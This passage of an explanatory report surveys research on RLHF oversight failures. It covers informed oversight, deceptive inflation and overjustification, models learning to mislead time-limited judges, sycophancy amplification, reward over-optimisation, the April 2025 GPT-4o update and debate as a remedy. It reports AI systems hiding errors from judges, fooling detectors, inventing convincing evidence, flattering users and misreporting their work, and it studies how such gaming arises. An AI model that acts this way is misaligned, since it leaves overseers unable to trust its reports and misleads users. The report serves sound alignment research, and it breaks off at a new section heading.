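Training the agent to imitate an expert's drawings doesn't remove the difficulty. One method trains a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's pictures from the expert's, and rewards the agent for pictures that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator may be no better at recognising copies than the judge was. Developers can't help by giving it a record of how the agent made each picture, because that would reveal which pictures were the agent's. Inferring the expert's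 goals from the expert's behaviour and turning them into a reward function leaves the same problem, because a function that scores transcripts is another judge and needs the information that the first one lacked.

### Showing the judge how the work was done

Christiano's remedy is to let the judge see how the agent computed its action. This can be easy if the agent looked up a particular painting, because developers can show that painting to the judge. It is much harder if the agent memorised the painting during training, because the copy is spread across its parameters. *Informed oversight* notes that the judge must understand something about how the agent thinks, so the remedy may not carry over from one kind of agent to another.

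The agent could also explain its own work, for example by pointing out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it trained on. But Christiano notes that giving the judge useful information will sometimes lower the agent's score. An agent that admits to copying gets a 2 instead of a 9. Rewarding explanations separately would help only if the judge could tell a complete explanation from one that leaves out the copied picture, and that requires the judge to detect the copying, which is the original problem. Christiano concludes that training an agent both to score well and to inform the judge requires a new approach.

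*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests a way to manage without explanations. The judge needs only a check with a small chance of catching the forbidden behaviour, and a penalty that grows as that chance shrinks. Suppose the judge compares each drawing with a random 1% of existing pictures, and an undetected copy gets a reward of 9. If the penalty for a detected copy is 900, the average reward for copying is 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 900, or about −0.1, so an honest drawing is the better choice.

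Such a reward works in theory, but training on it would be difficult. A policy that copies 100 times has a 37% chance of never being caught, and until it is caught, each copy earns 9 and training makes copying more likely. False alarms are also a problem. If the check wrongly flags one honest drawing in a hundred, the average penalty per honest drawing is 9, more than the drawing earns.

### Refusing to approve what the judge does not understand

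In an online discussion of the problem, a reader asked Christiano why the judge could not give a low score to any action it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the judge's level, but developers could strengthen the judge later.

Christiano replied that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend on many such actions. Gradient descent can teach an agent these actions without producing an explanation for anyone else. A developer whose judge rejects them all will therefore train a less capable agent than a developer who takes more risks.

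The reader then asked why the judge couldn't approve an action on the grounds that similar actions had turned out well. Christiano accepted that people rely on this sort of evidence and can't do without it, but he thinks using it brings the danger back. His example is an agent that protects a computer system and gets a high reward whenever no attack seems to have happened. The agent would have an excellent record if it fooled the attack detector.

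Christiano also doubts that a judge can separate the actions it understands from the ones it doesn't, because any real action has many consequences and the judge will foresee only some of them. The reader pointed out that a judge who made all the decisions alone would miss consequences too. According to Christiano, the difference is that people who devise a sophisticated plan usually know why it works. The exception is a plan that someone finds through a very powerful search, which he considers dangerous for the same reason as the agent's plans.

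Refusal is therefore a safeguard, but how much the judge loses by it depends on the task. A judge who can check every line of a short program loses little by rejecting the lines that make no sense. But if the judge rejects pictures whenever they might be copies, they will have to reject all of them, because any picture might be a copy.

### Judges who see part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when the judge sees only part of the agent's behaviour. For instance, someone rating a chatbot's answer may not see the web pages the chatbot read. In their model, the judge uses these partial observations to form a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise the apparent return, meaning the return the judge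 believes it achieved.

In any run, the judge may overestimate the true return or underestimate it. Averaged over many runs,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to the judge with the policy that is really best, and define two ways in which the first can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation means that the judge overestimates it more and its apparent return is higher.
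- Overjustification means that the judge underestimates it less and its true return is lower.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the judge's overestimation minus the judge's underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation makes it a case of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation makes it a case of overjustification.

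In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the judge reads a log. The agent can install the software normally, use a command that hides error messages, or skip the installation. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not errors are hidden, but the log shows no message if the installation fails with errors hidden or if the agent skips it.

Suppose that success is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0, and that the installation works half the time. When the log is silent, a trusting judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and a suspicious judge thinks there is a 90% chance. The returns are:

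| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, trusting judge | Apparent return, suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The agent should show its errors in this case, and the suspicious judge trains it to do so. The trusting judge trains it to hide them, which is deceptive inflation.

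Suspicion causes a different problem when the installation is unlikely to work. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, trying it openly is worth −2.6, so the agent should skip it. But the suspicious judge still values skipping at −5.4, because the silent log makes the judge suspect a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail so that the judge sees it trying, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much work was done.

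Small simulations with an artificial judge produced both faults. Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the judge's exact beliefs on seeing each log, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not. They attributed one of the three to luck. In the installation example, the judge's choices can't show how much they dislike hidden errors after a success, because a success looks the same whether or not errors were hidden, so more comparisons would not help. Nobody knows a real judge's beliefs this precisely, although Lang and colleagues prove that, when the judge's choices do determine the goal, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors.

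DPO has the same weakness because it learns from the same choices. But the theorem is about the policy that looks best after unlimited comparisons, and real training may stop well short of it.

### Time-limited judges in 2024

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, who had three minutes to assess the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run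 the program on their own tests.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and had first been fine-tuned on demonstrations. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

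The judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Correctness hardly changed, but the judgements did:

| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
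| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the number of errors cannot explain the result. The judges also put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

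Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after RLHF the inventions were more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions. These programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

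Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether the argument was true. The model being trained received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them.

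A model in that position can do little more than guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward during RLHF, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

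Another of Chandna and colleagues' tests suggests that the missing text does not fully explain the reward hacking in the original set-up, although they say it does. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model or prompts must therefore explain part of the difference, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

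In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that the flawed reward was part of the design, because people with little time can't check long articles. They also say that they never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. Many real judges are limited in this way, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. A reader commenting on the critique argues that the finding shrinks from "RLHF misleads people by default" to "badly implemented RLHF might".

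The reading experiment also differs from Christiano's problem in that the model usually had no way to determine the right answer, whereas his agent has the information that it copied the picture. The experiment shows that a model can learn to give answers that sound right when neither it nor its reward model has the facts.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues still say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human judges on either task, so the size of the effect on people in a sounder set-up is unknown.

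### Mistakes, training and intention

The claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people can mean that judges make mistakes, that training reinforces answers that benefit from those mistakes, or that the model intends to deceive. The evidence for these claims is very different.

Before any RLHF, the readers in Wen and colleagues' study were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People are inconsistent on easier material too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. The paper suggests that people often have no real preference about routine replies, so not all of this variation is error. Random variation does limited damage, because a policy can't exploit errors that have no pattern. Errors that many judges share,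 such as the preference for agreement analysed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), are more dangerous.

There is good evidence that training can produce behaviour that judges mistakenly reward. This happened with real judges in the simulated hand experiment, and the programming model learned to pass the kind of simple tests that its judges wrote. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has appeared in deployed products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiments show how often it happens in ordinary RLHF with hired judges. Their own result suggests that this depends on how else the model can score well. When the model could work out the right answer and the reward model could check it, answering correctly was the easier way to get a high score.

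A system can mislead the judge without intending to deceive, that is, without choosing an action because it will give the judge a false belief. The hand could learn its position from the scores alone, without representing the camera or the judge. Lang and colleagues call a policy "deceptive" if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of a higher score, and their proof does not refer to the agent's intentions.

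The distinction matters because Christiano hopes that a judge who sees how an agent planned to exploit a bias can avoid being exploited. In the same online discussion, a reader described an agent whose thoughts about something unrelated happen to trigger a flaw in the judge. Training keeps that way of thinking because it scores well, but a judge who searched the agent's reasoning for a plan to deceive would find none. Another researcher replied that the flaw should develop gradually, so regular inspections during training could catch it early. He acknowledged that nobody yet knows exactly what the inspections should look for.

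Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these programs. The model's activity may have contained no sign of dishonesty, or the method may have missed one.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) looked for a more deliberate kind of deception, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a subtly wrong answer. It compared six models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, some trained only with supervised fine-tuning and others also with DPO. The supervised-only models did this slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and DPO does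 not search for high-scoring replies the way a policy-gradient method does.

Evidence of intention to deceive comes mainly from tests of particular models. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise to a supervisor depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is closer to intention than anything the simulated hand did. But the test does not show whether o3 wanted the supervisor to believe something false or didn't care what the supervisor believed.

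## What training does with a judge's systematic errors

A judge's errors may be random or systematic, and the two kinds affect training very differently. Suppose careful judges would prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, but they click the wrong button in a random fifth of the comparisons. The better answer then wins 74% of the time. The difference between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher, and with enough comparisons a reward model will almost certainly learn that.

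Suppose two answers are equally good, but judges add 0.5 to the score of the one that agrees with the user. They will choose that answer 62% of the time. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of this 62% more precise but does not remove the bias.

### How a small bias grows

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β sets how strict the penalty is. If the two answers start out equally likely, a bonus of 0.5 for the agreeable one has these effects:

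| β | Probability of the agreeable answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99% |

The judges' bias is the same in every row. The policy matches the judges' split when β is 1 and exaggerates it when β is smaller, as in the earlier example of blunt and gentle answers.

The bias does no harm when the answers are equally good. But suppose the agreeable answer is worse by 0.3. With their bonus of 0.5, judges still rate it 0.2 higher, and training at β = 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The judges' average score goes up while average true quality goes down, which is called over-optimisation. If the agreeable answer is worse by 0.7, judges rate it 0.2 lower despite the bonus, and training cuts its probability to 12%. So a biased judge can still train the policy in the right direction if the real difference in quality is large enough.

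### When agreement with false beliefs rises

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when reward training makes it more common. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the belief. They then average e^(r/β) over the starting policy's replies in each group. Training to the KL-penalised optimum makes agreement more likely exactly when the agreeing group has the higher average.

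If the penalty is strict, training increases the share of the group with the higher average reward. If it is loose, a few replies with very high rewards can decide which group grows. Suppose half of the starting policy's replies agree with the user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. At β = 2, training raises the share of agreeing replies to 55%. At β = 0.5, it lowers their share to 15%, because the corrections that score 3 become much more common. A loose penalty can also increase the share of agreeing replies, if a few of them are unusually persuasive.

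Shapira and colleagues add that a policy confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, because it gives so few agreeing replies for training to amplify, but this holds only for light training. With a bonus of 0.5 and β at 0.1, a policy that agreed with false beliefs 1% of the time would end up agreeing with them 60% of the time.

They also trace the reward gap to the judges. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which judges prefer an agreeing reply to a correction, so the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose 80% of the agreeing replies beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other 20%, which are absurd, win only 2% of the time. Judges prefer agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so light training would reduce agreement slightly.

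To test how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unjustified challenge. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies written to support the user had the higher average score. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

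The instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and a policy that reaches the optimum exactly, none of which holds in real training.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In this report's notation, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

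λ = β × log(average of e^(r/β) for agreeing replies / average of e^(r/β) for corrections)

or zero if that is negative. In the example with two equally good answers, λ comes to exactly 0.5, which cancels the judges' bonus. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the penalty produces the one closest to ordinary RLHF. It does not remove any sycophancy that the starting policy already had. It also requires a program that can recognise false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may exploit that program's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

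### What judges over-reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the judgements themselves. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset collected by Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the judges' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

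No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Judges also rewarded truthfulness. Training can amplify an effect of this size. A reply that wins 56% of the time has a Bradley-Terry advantage of about 0.24. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy would give the favored one a probability of 92%.

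In a second test, the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. They compared truthful replies with sycophantic ones, which argued persuasively for the misconception. The test was deliberately severe, since each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction in 95% of cases. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

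During reinforcement learning with that reward model, the language model gave more flattering feedback and repeated more of its users' mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common. The language model was also sycophantic before reward training began, so human judgements cannot be the only cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that such studies overstate the judges' bias, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons:

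| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd-workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak everywhere and almost absent in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, it was 14.5 points when the user made a correct factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral claim, which supports the view that judges often reward agreement for good reason. Chatbot Arena fits that view less well, because the preference there was 23.4 points for invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, judges slightly preferred responses that didn't agree with such claims, so the bias depends heavily on who the judges are and what they were asked to do.

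A weak bias in the data may still become a strong one in the policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this, since they did not train any models on these comparisons. They point out that a reward model might learn to reward agreement from many users who are correct, and then also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

The researchers tested whether training amplifies a judge's bias, using a language model as the judge because they could control its bias through its instructions. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For each value, one judge rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite, and each judge's rewards were used to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model. The two groups' rates of wrongly agreeing with users differed by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66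 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The gap was small even though the researchers had picked values they expected to make it large, but it was still growing when training stopped.

Judges and reward models also favour length. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, the scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons correlated weakly with reply length (0.16). When Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random half of the comparisons, which left no information about quality, the correlation rose to 0.39. Random errors can therefore do harm when they obscure the judges' real preferences, because the reward model can then rely on a simple feature such as length, which the policy can exploit.

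The evidence about confident tone is weaker. Shapira and colleagues list assertiveness and a lack of hedging among the styles that reward models may favour, but do not measure the effect. Confidence is also hard to separate from quality, because someone who knows the answer usually has less reason to hedge.

### Choices that people did not make

All these methods assume that a judge's click records a preference. Wu tested this with a technique from psychology. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, and after each choice they saw the selected reply again and explained why it was better. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead.

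Participants reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four. One participant had chosen a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply for its "specific and accurate information", although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier studies found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions.

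The 91% figure probably overstates how little people noticed. Participants could not look back at the two replies side by side, some explanations matched the original choice instead of the swapped one, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Even so, the experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a preference they never expressed, so a written explanation is poor evidence that a judgement was sound. It does not show that the original choices were wrong.

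If judges' choices are least stable on close calls, their errors will cluster there. Wu found that where errors fall matters more than how many there are. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Ordinary quality checks would not reveal a moderate number of random errors. Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points. With 50% swapped, best-of-N sampling did no better than picking replies at random, yet the reward model's scores still rose steadily with N.

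### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because they have to judge new replies at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a fixed reward model and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on comparisons labelled by the fixed model. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

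Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The gold score followed these curves, where a and b are numbers fitted to the data:

- With reinforcement learning, gold score = d × (a − b × log d)
- With best-of-N sampling, gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.5. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score then changes as follows:

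| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

By the end of the table, training has undone all the improvement in the gold score, although the proxy's score is at its highest. a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the gold score predictable. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Larger policies gained less from training because they started out better, but they over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

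Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably raise the gold score. In their experiments, then, the penalty only limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping training early would have.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the over-optimisation curve found in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent it either, and may have made it worse. Larger models seem to do better in this setting, since a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects earlier findings on model size, cites evidence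 that more capable systems often exploit faulty rewards, so larger models are not always safer.

Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the improvement in true reward grows roughly as

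√(the smaller of log M and K)

They derived this from a simplified problem in which the learner picks the best of many random numbers after seeing some pairwise comparisons. With few comparisons, the learner does not know enough to benefit from more freedom, so K should grow only as fast as log M. They then tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold scores, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If K is large enough, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the improvement by only about 11%.

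These experiments leave out the judge's own mistakes. They treat the gold model as right by definition, so the proxy can only be wrong by failing to predict it. If a human judge overrated agreeable answers by 0.5, the gold score would include that extra 0.5, and a graph of the gold score would show an improvement when answers had only become more agreeable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered people, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

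In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had seemed useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The two-answer example shows how suddenly this can happen. If the main reward is 0.3 higher for a correction than for an agreeable answer, a policy that starts with equal probabilities ends up giving the agreeable answer 5% of the time at β = 0.1. If users' ratings then add 0.5 to the agreeable answer's reward, its probability rises to 88%.

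OpenAI's standard test results had looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to their concerns. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured whether users liked the model, which is what the new reward had been increasing.

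To measure sycophancy, Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models, all now superseded, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and then told them they were wrong. The models changed 15% to 34% of their answers, compared with 4% to 11% when they were only asked "Are you sure?" On average, 19.4% of all answers went from right to wrong under pressure and 6.1% from wrong to right. That should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

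Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead count how often a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Across 14 models, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A test without such profiles could therefore miss much of the sycophancy of a chatbot that stores information about its users.

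### Learning the judge's errors perfectly

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes. A model that learns to predict their ratings accurately will therefore learn the mistakes too, and will misrepresent what people want. He concludes that a sufficiently powerful system that perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the raters.

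Training on judges' ratings also rewards the judges' systematic mistakes. In the two-answer example, a perfect reward model gives the agreeable answer an extra 0.5 because the judges do. A better reward model would close the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not the gap between the judges' opinion and the truth. The amount of damage depends on how strongly training optimizes the policy for the reward, which developers can limit.

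The KL penalty is the usual way to limit how much a policy exploits judges' errors. The inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' proof applies to errors as well as improvements. Suppose the judges' errors on the starting policy's replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then a policy with a KL divergence of 2 from the starting policy can raise the average error by at most √(2 × 2) = 2.

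This protection is much weaker if a few replies fool the judges completely. Suppose one reply has a starting probability of one in a million, and all the others get a reward of 0. Making that reply certain requires a KL divergence of only about 13.8, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of about 1.4. If judges overrate the reply by more than that, it becomes the policy's most likely answer. Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how common and how extreme such replies are, and experiments on ordinary chatbot answers provide little evidence about either for a far more capable system.

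New human comparisons help with a different problem, which is that the reward model gives unreliable scores to replies unlike those people have already compared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. But new comparisons from the same judges will contain the same bias.

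Developers can address the bias explicitly by penalising agreement with false beliefs, or by choosing different judges and instructions, which may be why Community Alignment shows so little preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations it scored. These remedies deal with errors that somebody had already noticed, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that finds unnoticed errors, which developers wouldn't know to penalise.

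## Whether the human judge can be strengthened or replaced

Developers can address unnoticed errors by helping the human judge notice more of them. They can also have a model do the judging, limit how far ahead training optimizes for the judge's approval, or reward measured results instead of opinions.

### Critiques and debate

The simplest way to help the judge is to have a second model write a critique that lists the work's faults. In Christiano's example of the copied picture, a critic that recognised the copy could name the original, and the judge would then compare two pictures instead of searching through ten million. Critiques are useful wherever checking a fault is easier than finding it.

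The critic also needs an incentive to report real faults. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Each model therefore has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The judge can then choose correctly while knowing less than either model, provided that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

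Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short arguments, one copy defending a true statement and the other a false one. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

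| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point rise for single judges overstates how much debate helped. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so judges who guessed at random after reading would have gained about 9 points. The percentages also imply that the group had only about 92 people, too few to rule out guessing at 57.6% accuracy. The evidence is stronger when the researchers add the people who read a debate and then discussed it in groups. This larger sample was right 61.3% of the time before the discussion. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, so developers could train only on confident judgements. The discussions did not raise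 accuracy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate did better than a single adviser at helping judges assess claims about COVID-19. When a single adviser argued against the initial beliefs of judges who accepted the scientific consensus, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

### Evidence without verdicts

On a more practical task, debate did not help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd-workers to check the factual accuracy of sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. A fact-checking model had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, and showed different groups of workers different parts of its work.

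People judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations. This help raised their accuracy where the model's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts were up to 86% accurate when the model was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Showing people two opposing reports, set out like a short debate, made no significant difference.

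The model alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the 280 uncertain cases by majority vote, and to 91.3% when people did so with the quotations. But the people with quotations took part later, when many had more practice. In a third round, practised people working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The quotations no longer improved their judgements, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Some of the apparent benefit of the quotations may therefore have come from practice.

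Jain and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. As models improve, the difficulty may shift from finding useful help to knowing when to overrule it.

### Recursive reward modelling

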